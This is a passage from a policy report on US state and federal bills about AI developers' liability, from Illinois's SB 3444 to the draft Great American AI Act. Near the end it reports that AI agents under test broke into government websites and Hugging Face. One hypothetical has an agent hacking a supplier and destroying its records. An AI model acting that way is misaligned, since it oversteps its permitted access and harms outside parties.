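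A developer qualified for the shield if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met two conditions:

1. It had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
2. It had published a transparency report when it released the model.

The bill listed topics for the protocol but set no minimum standard of safety. It required the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so a company that stopped monitoring its model after the release might have kept the shield. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the EU code in 2025, so they would have had little more to do to qualify.

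SB 3444 would have blocked negligence claims against a developer whose carelessly released model helped a terrorist make a nerve agent if the attack seriously injured 100 or more people, unless the developer had been reckless. If the attack injured 99, the victims could still have sued. The bill would have removed liability for the accidents with the largest damages, where expected payments might be large enough to affect a developer's decisions. In Ramakrishnan's example, a basic safety programme was worth buying for a developer with $5 billion in assets because it reduced the company's expected loss by $50 million. Under SB 3444, the programme would have saved the company nothing in liability, unless going without it counted as reckless.

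The shield would not have covered a cyberattack that human hackers directed with a model's help, because the second category required the model to act without meaningful human intervention. The shield would also have lapsed if the federal government had adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that this seemed to be a change of strategy, because the company had until then mostly opposed bills that could make AI labs liable. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The claim about reducing risk is weak. The protocols might have reduced risk a little, but the main developers already published similar documents, and the shield removed a reason to do more than they promised.

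Legal scholars sharply criticized the bill. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities do not usually escape liability by showing that they lacked intent or recklessness. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Lior was referring to strict liability, which courts have not applied to AI developers. But the shield would have protected developers more than even ordinary negligence law does, because a careless developer would not have been liable.

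Anthropic announced in April that it opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would have given Anthropic the same protection as OpenAI and saved it money in a disaster, although opposing it also suited Anthropic's reputation for caution. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that also opposed the bill, said that 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Asking about "exempting" companies encourages that answer, but such a large majority would still worry a legislator.

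### Anthropic's alternative and the law that passed

Anthropic supported a rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Munis reported that the bill would hold developers liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. The bill's text contains no such rule and would have given an injured child's family no new claim. It would have required large chatbot providers to publish and follow a child protection plan and to report a child's death or injury within 15 days. The Attorney General could have sought up to $50,000 per violation from a chatbot provider and up to $1 million from a large frontier developer.

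Under the more important provision of SB 3261, a large frontier developer could not "use or deploy" a frontier model if doing so posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. This revived the prohibition that New York had just dropped, and it also covered models that the company used only internally. However, the maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, which would hardly have deterred a company that expected to earn billions from the model.

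Neither company's preferred bill passed. SB 3444 never reached a vote in committee. The Senate set a deadline of 27 March, extended it three times and returned the bill to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI later disavowed the liability shield. SB 3261 also failed, according to *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's survey of selected bills in five states.

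The legislature instead passed SB 315, which resembled the laws of California and New York. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, the Daily Herald reported, and only five senators voted against it. The House vote was unanimous. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar, according to Capitol News Illinois.

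Unlike the other two laws, SB 315 requires an annual audit by an independent firm, starting in 2028. An engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, denied any private right of action but preserved all existing duties and remedies. These included negligence claims over catastrophes, from which SB 3444 offered immunity. OpenAI supported that immunity at the start of the spring but ended up supporting SB 315. The signed law kept enforcement with the Attorney General and the maximum penalties at $1 million and $3 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

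| Law | In force | Maximum penalty per violation | Who can sue for it | Stronger provision that did not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million | Attorney General | $10 million penalty; outside audits |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | Ban on unreasonably risky deployment; $10 million and $30 million penalties; outside audits |
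| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | Ban on unreasonably risky use or deployment, in the rival SB 3261 |

None of the three laws caps total penalties, so a company that broke many rules could owe more than the maximum for one violation. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of supervision. The engrossed Illinois text let the state's emergency management agency charge $1,000 for each day a company failed to file.

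### Bills for stricter liability

Weil had worked with legislators in Rhode Island and New York on bills to increase developers' liability. Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, came closest to what he wanted. It would have made the developer of a covered model liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the same conduct by a human would have been a tort or a crime. The developer could not have avoided liability by showing that it had taken precautions.

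Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to settle a dispute over an invoice, and the agent breaks into the supplier's network and destroys its records. Under negligence law, the supplier has to identify something the developer carelessly did or failed to do. Under the Rhode Island bill, the supplier could have pointed to the break-in itself, since a human employee who did the same would have committed a crime. The bill would have made developers strictly liable only when a model's conduct fell short of the standards that apply to people, so a developer would not have paid for every accident involving its model. The customer burned by following the home-repair assistant's advice could not have sued under the bill, because she was a user.

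The bill did not become law. Steptoe reports that New York's A 8833, which would also have made developers of covered models strictly liable for certain injuries, failed too.

Illinois considered a more conventional approach in Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). The bill would have set rules for suing the developer of an AI system over a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. It would have treated a deployer that substantially changed the product as a developer. It would also have helped settle whether an AI system counts as a product. The bill failed, but in the same session SB 315, a disclosure bill that Edly-Allen also sponsored, became law with almost no opposition. These outcomes are better evidence of a difference between the two kinds of bill than a comparison across states, where the sponsors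 and politics also differ.

### A safe harbour through private certification

Under California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the Attorney General would have approved private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers that met them. Certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Dean Ball had proposed a similar system of private governance.

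SB 813 would have required more of developers than SB 3444, because an outside body would have judged their precautions. Unlike negligence law, it would also have given developers a way to know before an accident whether a jury would later consider them careful enough. Its weakness was that certifiers would have had an incentive to be lenient, since developers could have chosen among competing ones. An injured person would have lost part of her claim because of a certificate she had no say in. The Attorney General's approval was meant to prevent lenient certification, but the state would have had to understand frontier safety well enough to notice when a certifier was too easy on its clients.

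SB 813 did not become law either, but Steptoe lists a 2026 measure enacted in Virginia that also concerns independent verification organisations, along with the legislature's technology commission.

### Companion chatbots

SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots that Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, was the clearest success for people who wanted to sue. It applies to companies that offer chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which may include general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, but not bots used only for customer service. Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

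A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 10,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty for a single violation of its catastrophic risk framework. The difference arises because this law lets victims sue, while only one public office can enforce the law on catastrophic risk frameworks.

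However, SB 243 covers only a few kinds of failure. It would have done little for the student in the earlier example even if he had lived in California, because it requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts but not for delusions. He would have had to rely on negligence or product liability. The frontier developer that licensed the model to the start-up is also not an operator under the law unless it offers the chatbot to users itself.

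On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have prohibited companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that companies would respond by keeping minors off chatbots altogether. New York has had a companion chatbot law since November 2025, but only the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

Bills that would have covered bad advice from ordinary chatbots failed in both New York and Illinois. The Illinois bill, SB 3368, shows how little some of them would have required of frontier developers. According to Steptoe, it would have barred businesses from disclaiming liability for financial loss or injury caused by their chatbots' misleading answers. The burned customer could have used this rule against the hardware chain but not against the company that built the model, because the bill excluded outside developers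 that license their technology.

### How far the pattern holds

Disclosure duties passed more easily than liability for catastrophic harm. Several Illinois disclosure bills failed in 2026, but at least one, SB 3312, shared its title with SB 315, which evidently superseded it. By late July, both chambers in Massachusetts had passed versions of a large economic development bill that included disclosure rules and audits for frontier developers. The only right to sue that Steptoe describes in those provisions is for employees. No state bill that increased developers' liability for catastrophes got as far.

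Cost probably explains much of this. California's legislature noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires them to continue, with a maximum penalty of $1 million or $3 million, costs them little and makes their competitors publish frameworks too. Under strict liability, only a company's assets would have limited what it could lose. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, and by 2026 OpenAI also supported laws like it.

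But the failures of SB 3444 and SB 813 show that industry did not always get its way. Legislatures refused both to increase liability for catastrophes and to reduce it. They left the subject to negligence law, and the three frontier safety laws expressly preserve existing remedies. A developer's largest possible liability is therefore about the same as it was before 2025, and just as uncertain.

The second half of the pattern, that rights to sue passed mainly for chatbots and children, is weaker. SB 243 fits it, but AB 1064 and New York's companion law show that neither subject guaranteed such a right. Private rights to sue over AI were also hard to pass on other subjects. Illinois bills on personalised pricing and on training with users' data contained them and failed. Supporters of chatbot bills could name children who had died, an advantage over supporters of SB 1047 and its successors,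 who were asking legislators to act on disasters that had not happened.

California's AB 316 does not fit the pattern, because it is a liability law that covers frontier developers and is not limited to chatbots or children. Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

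AB 316 most likely passed because it takes so little away from defendants. Air Canada had tried a version of the forbidden argument when it suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the Canadian tribunal rejected it without any such statute. Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else. In the burned customer's case, the developer could not argue that the assistant had decided by itself to leave out the warning about cutting the power, but it could still blame the hardware chain or the customer.

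## Liability bills in Congress, 2023 to August 2026

Between June 2023 and August 2026, members of Congress proposed giving injured people a nationwide right to sue, and also proposed overriding the state law they rely on now. Congress enacted none of the proposals. The dispute did not follow party lines. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, kept introducing bills to expose AI companies to lawsuits, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the first of them.

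### The Section 230 bill of 2023

On 14 June 2023, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have removed an online service's protection under Section 230 whenever the conduct behind a claim involved the service's "use or provision" of generative AI. It created no new right to sue, so a claimant would still have needed an existing ground such as negligence or defamation.

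AI developers may have had little Section 230 protection to lose. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. If a man asked an image generator for a fake photograph of his neighbour shoplifting and posted it on a social network, the network could rely on Section 230 because he supplied the picture. The generator's maker would have a harder time doing so, because its own system produced the picture. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies* (2023), used such "deepfakes" as its main example of harm. In the formula given earlier, the bill would have raised s, the chance that a harm ends in payment, only where a court would otherwise have accepted a Section 230 defence.

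TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI puts all user-generated content at risk* presents a letter that the think tank signed with twelve other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Chamber of Progress. TechFreedom argued that predictive text, search suggestions and moderation tools increasingly use generative AI, so ordinary websites would have to give up modern software to keep their immunity. It also warned that lawyers would sue the maker of a tool instead of the person who misused it, because the maker has more money.

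The first argument was strong because "involves" is a loose word. A platform that screened posts with a language model might have lost its protection for a libellous post the model let through. But TechFreedom went too far when it suggested that websites would face liability for everything on them. The bill applied only where generative AI played a part in the conduct at issue, and it kept the separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

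In September 2023 the two senators published a broader framework, which proposed licences for developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. It also proposed private rights of action against AI companies, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023), which reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. On 13 December, Hawley instead brought the Section 230 bill to the Senate floor and asked for it to pass by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop.

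Cruz objected that no committee had considered the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). He agreed that Section 230 was too broad but preferred to reform it, and he feared that heavy-handed regulation would stifle innovation. Hawley replied that he only wanted to let parents go to court, and his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023) quotes him as wanting "no special protections from government". Cruz's complaint about procedure was fair, but the Commerce Committee, which had held the bill since June, did not take it up afterwards. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

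### The four claims in the AI LEAD Act

In 2025 Hawley backed a bill that went much further, the AI LEAD Act. He and Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 29 September, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Durbin had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified about children harmed by chatbots. The act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court.

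The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) covers any software that uses algorithms to make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. This could include a simple program for ranking job applicants as well as a frontier model. The Act's definition of a product's design includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody had designed the behaviour that caused the harm.

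A claimant could sue the developer on any of four grounds:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the product, and this caused the harm.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings. The claimant must prove that it knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. It need not warn of an obvious danger, but the court would presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18.
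3. The developer made a specific promise about the product, the product did not live up to it, and harm followed.
4. The product was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when somebody used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

On the first ground, the claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant would not have to prove this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific fault if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. If the product broke an applicable safety law, the court would have to treat it as defective for the risks that law addresses. Compliance would help the developer but would not be conclusive.

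The bill applies the alternative-design rule to the first ground and does not define "defective condition" for the fourth. A claimant would argue that she could sue on the fourth ground without proving an alternative design. The developer would answer that a design cannot be defective if nobody could have made a better one. If a frontier model failed in a way no known precaution would have prevented, the outcome would depend on which argument the court accepted.

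### Deployers, waivers and who may sue

The bill would put most of the liability on developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it intentionally misused the system or substantially modified it in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, provided that the developer was taking part and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and then seek reimbursement. In the earlier example of a developer with $5 billion and a $200 billion catastrophe, the developer's business customers might face claims for harm that it could not cover.

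Four groups could sue:

- the US Attorney General
- state attorneys general
- individuals or their legal representatives
- classes of individuals

The list does not include companies, although the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer". If an AI agent destroyed a supplier's records, the supplier could not sue under the Act unless its owner could sue as an individual. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill does not specify an amount.

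The AI LEAD Act defines harm more broadly than most tort law and much more broadly than the revised PLD. Its definition covers physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. If an AI agent paid the wrong bills and cost 50,000 users $200 each, they could recover $10 million in a class action under the Act if they proved one of the four grounds. They could recover nothing under the revised PLD, because the loss is purely financial.

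The ban on waivers would make such a class action practical. Companies often require customers to give up class actions and take disputes to private arbitration, where few people would spend thousands of dollars to recover $200. The bill would make a term unenforceable if it waives a right, rules out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability. The ban would cover contracts between developers and deployers as well as consumer terms. It is less clear whether a developer could still require a deployer by contract to reimburse it, since that would shift the cost without reducing what the victim can collect.

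### The burned customer's claim

Suppose the AI LEAD Act becomes law and the customer lives in California. The home-repair assistant failed to warn her about a live socket, and her medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $1 million. She sues the frontier developer and the hardware chain.

She no longer has to persuade a judge that the assistant is a product. The chain will then ask to leave the case, arguing that it only used the model as the developer intended. She can reply that the chain designed the assistant's instructions and sold the assistant under its own name, which arguably makes it a developer too. If she loses that argument, the frontier developer will be the only defendant left and will find it harder to blame the chain.

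For the first ground, she needs evidence of a better design. Her expert might add a short instruction for the model to tell users to cut the power before any electrical work, then test it. If the model gives the warning in 98 of 100 trials and the instruction costs almost nothing, she has a good case. The second ground is weaker because the developer will argue that the danger of a live wire is obvious to any adult, although that argument would fail if she were 16. The third ground requires a promise, such as an advertised claim that the assistant always includes essential safety steps. On the fourth, she argues that the model was unreasonably dangerous, no matter how carefully the developer had tested it.

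She still has to prove that the omission caused her burns, so she loses if she would have ignored a warning. The bill creates no presumption of causation like those in the AILD and the revised PLD.

Existing California law is better for her on one point, because it makes the developer justify its design, while the federal rule makes her prove that a better design was available. She would so bring claims under both. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states keep stronger protections that follow its principles. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's commentary, therefore describes the bill as a safety net of minimal protection.

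The federal claim would matter more in a state where any fault of her own bars a negligence claim, because touching the wire carelessly could defeat her claim there. The AI LEAD Act does not mention the claimant's own fault, so federal courts would have to choose a rule. They would be unlikely to choose one that strict, since the fourth ground covers foreseeable misuse.

Plaintiffs in American injury cases usually pay their own lawyers, often with a third of what they recover. Under the bill, the court can also order the developer to pay a winning plaintiff's reasonable legal fees. If the court awarded $300,000 in fees and expert costs, the developer would owe $1.3 million instead of $1 million, which raises D by 30%. Fee awards also raise s, because lawyers would take cases that are too small to be worth bringing today.

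The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. A customer who discovered her injury and its cause in March 2025 would have four years to sue, until March 2029. A case already in court, such as the one over Adam Raine's death, would stay under the old rules. Barnes & Thornburg warned in *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* that this retroactivity raises concerns about due process and fairness. Congress may generally create civil liability for past conduct if it makes its intent clear, as this bill does, so the provision would probably survive a constitutional challenge to ordinary damages. The fairness objection is stronger, because a developer cannot change a model it released three years ago.

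### Support for the bill and its progress

The sponsors mainly argued that AI should be treated like other products. Hawley said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asked why AI should be different, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Twelve organisations endorsed the bill, including child-safety groups, the advocacy group Encode AI and one AI company, Bria. The trial lawyers' association and a law centre that represents families suing social media companies were also among the twelve, and both would gain from more lawsuits.

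The sponsors also stressed that the bill does not prescribe how companies build their systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, presents this as a way to protect innovation. This approach would spare developers the paperwork of SB 53, but they would learn what counts as a safe design only when courts decided cases.

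Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability applies fairly strongly here. A developer that had to pay for bad financial answers, and earned nothing extra for good ones, might stop answering financial questions. The alternative-design rule would limit this effect if courts applied it to all design claims. If they didn't, the bill's broad definition of harm would make the problem much worse than under a law that covered only physical injury.

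The AI LEAD Act would have added liability for frontier developers, much of it tied to training by the bill's definition of design. But the bill is poorly suited to harm that a model causes before release, because the design rule and the fourth ground both refer to the time of "sale or distribution". A company that lost control of an unreleased model would have a good argument that neither applied.

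Hawley was the only cosponsor when Durbin introduced the bill. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, which is the last action recorded in PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026. Durbin sat on the committee but could not schedule a vote because Republicans held the majority. That autumn, Hawley turned to a separate bill on hacking by AI agents, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

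### Immunity when professionals use AI

Three months before the AI LEAD Act, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced a bill to reduce developers' liability. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors its product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish three things before deployment:

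- a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards
- the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape its behaviour, including hidden system prompts and the guidance for people who rate its answers
- clear documentation for professionals on how the product fails and where they should use it

The developer could withhold trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. SB 53 requires nothing this specific about a model's instructions. But the disclosures would be voluntary, since a developer could avoid them by forgoing the immunity.

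Suppose a paediatrician asks an AI tool for an antibiotic dose and gets a figure ten times too high. The child loses her hearing, and the damages come to $3 million. Today her parents could sue the doctor for malpractice and the developer for negligence or, if a court accepted that software is a product, for a defect. Under the RISE Act they could normally sue only the doctor. If the doctor should have noticed the error but has only $1 million of insurance and few assets, the family may never collect the other $2 million. If even a careful doctor would have trusted the answer, the family would get nothing.

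The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer must also update its published documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering an important new type of failure. If the developer learned of the dosing fault on 1 March and published nothing by 31 March, it could be liable for an injury in April. The parents would have to prove that the missing update caused the injury, probably by showing that the doctor would have read it. The immunity would still cover an injury on 20 March.

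Lummis argued that professionals already have a duty to check the tools they use, and her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) quotes her as denying that the bill creates "blanket immunity". Her reasoning works well for a lawyer who can look up a case before citing it, but badly for doctors who buy software because it detects tumours they cannot see. Those doctors are poorly placed to catch its errors, and only the developer can reduce them.

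The RISE Act would lower s almost to zero for careless errors in professional use, but a frontier developer would remain liable to everyone else. The burned customer could still sue because she used the assistant directly, not through a professional. Lummis introduced the bill alone, and it did not advance beyond the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. Congress had not voted on it by its planned start date of 1 December 2025.

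### The moratorium and the executive order

A ban on state AI laws could have affected far more cases than the RISE Act, because almost all American injury law is state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. The bill exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, but listed civil liability among the AI-specific requirements that states could not impose.

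Ordinary negligence suits would probably have survived this moratorium, since the duty of reasonable care applies to everyone. The Supreme Court had also read similar words narrowly in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), holding that a federal limit on state boating laws did not block a common-law suit over an outboard motor. But a special liability statute, such as Rhode Island's strict liability bill, would have been unenforceable. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

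President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the government would have to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute. The order also gave AI companies no defence against people they had injured, so ordinary lawsuits continued as before.

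On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. Latham & Watkins described it as a call for broad preemption of state AI laws combined with "light-touch" regulation by existing agencies. According to Proskauer's *White House AI framework stakes out national policy position* (2026), the framework also covered liability protections, and the White House asked Congress to act by the end of the year. The framework was not a bill and did not change anyone's rights, but a statute based on it could have affected injury suits, depending on the protections and exemptions Congress wrote.

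### Senator Blackburn's draft

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released her own draft two days earlier. The initials of its formal title spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. The draft would have made AI companies easier to sue. Blackburn presented it as the single federal rulebook the president had requested, but IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* noted that it ran counter to his executive order.

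The draft has three main liability provisions. First, chatbot developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set minimum safeguards. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce this duty, though a state could seek damages for its residents. Second, the draft would repeal Section 230 for all online services. Third, one part uses the headings of the AI LEAD Act. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the same four grounds for suing a developer as that Act, which private claimants could also use.

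These provisions could reinforce each other. The AI LEAD Act treats a breach of safety regulations as proof of a defect, so if the FTC set rules for how chatbots must respond to signs of psychosis, a claimant could argue that a chatbot that broke them was automatically defective. An American user in the position of the Leipzig student would then not have to make the difficult argument about what a safe model should have done.

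The draft would also preempt certain state AI rules. But it expressly allows states to adopt stronger protections, and its general savings clause may leave considerable room for general state laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Ordinary injury suits should therefore survive, and plaintiffs would gain a federal alternative. The same clauses undercut the promise of a single set of rules, since developers would face federal claims in addition to most of the state ones.

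Blackburn had criticised Cruz and others for trying to limit state regulation without a federal law to replace it, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Her draft proposed such a law, but it included nearly everything AI companies disliked, from product liability to a rule that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use.

### The Great American AI Act

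On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), a 269-page document with a narrower proposal on preemption. The draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

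The draft protects injury lawsuits more explicitly than the 2025 moratorium did. It preserves state laws of general application, laws about what happens on or after deployment, and every remedy under state common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, confirms that product liability claims would remain, so the burned customer could still sue as she can today.

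The draft's effect on new state liability statutes is less certain. It appears that the draft would not preempt a law making developers strictly liable for harm after release, because such a law concerns events after deployment. But a developer could argue that liability for the way it trained a model regulates training. The draft would almost certainly preempt a state law requiring certain tests before release. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties, which Trahan's office calls "federalizing" them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft would not affect laws on companion chatbots.

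The federal duties for large frontier developers would be stricter than the state laws they would replace. These developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire a federally licensed auditor to assess it twice a year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists fines of up to $1 million per day for breaking the transparency rules.

The developer in the earlier example released its model without a promised three-week test. If a court counted each of the 21 days as a continuing breach, the developer could owe $21 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. It would still profit, since the early release was worth up to $105 million. An injunction would be the greater threat, and the draft lets federal and state attorneys general seek one.

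The audits could also help injured people prove negligence. SB 53 requires a company to describe its precautions, whereas a federal auditor would have to judge whether they were adequate and recommend corrections. A report that found a model's safeguards inadequate six months before a disaster would be strong evidence. As with SB 1047's safety plans, an exemption from public records requests would not normally stop a plaintiff from obtaining the reports.

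The draft, however, gives licensed auditors immunity under federal and state law for losses from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model would therefore owe nothing. The drafters evidently adapted this section from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, since it still refers to a "covered countermeasure" given to the injured person.

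There is a reasonable case for giving auditors some protection, because few firms would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But a cap on damages would have met that concern without giving them complete immunity for carelessness. The developer gets no such immunity, so its expected payments would change little. They might rise slightly, since no auditor would share the damages.

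Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* names two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, quickly challenged its preemption clause. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, even though it incorporated two bills by Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the commission. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over preemption.

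The draft Great American AI Act also faced Republican resistance. The White House distrusted any approach that placed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee. Its sponsors wanted comments on the text before introducing it as a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

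| Proposal | Main rule on liability | Sponsors | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) | No Section 230 defence where a claim involves generative AI | Hawley, Blumenthal | Cruz blocked passage, 13 December 2023 |
| State-law moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement of AI-specific state laws for ten years | House Republicans | Senate removed it, 1 July 2025 |
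| RISE Act (S. 2081) | Conditional immunity when professionals use AI | Lummis | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, 12 June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Federal product liability claim against developers | Durbin, Hawley | Referred to Senate Judiciary Committee, 29 September 2025 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Duty of care for chatbots, product liability, repeal of Section 230 | Blackburn | Draft released, 18 March 2026 |
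| Great American AI Act | Three-year ban on state laws about model development; injury suits preserved | Obernolte, Trahan | Draft released, 4 June 2026 |

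## Liability for rogue AI agents in Washington, September to December 2026

In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing broke into outside computer systems. Their targets included US government websites and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Supporters of liability for catastrophes could now cite real break-ins.

Congress's first responses dealt with control and security. In July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. On 3 September, a Democratic and a Republican representative announced a bill to set security standards for companies, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. That month, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called the company's conduct "reckless",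 LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. By the end of September, Hawley was planning a liability bill based on the legal standard of recklessness.

### The White House's preference for existing law

The Trump administration argued that existing law already gave companies enough reason to be careful. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, also thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone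 Rogue*).

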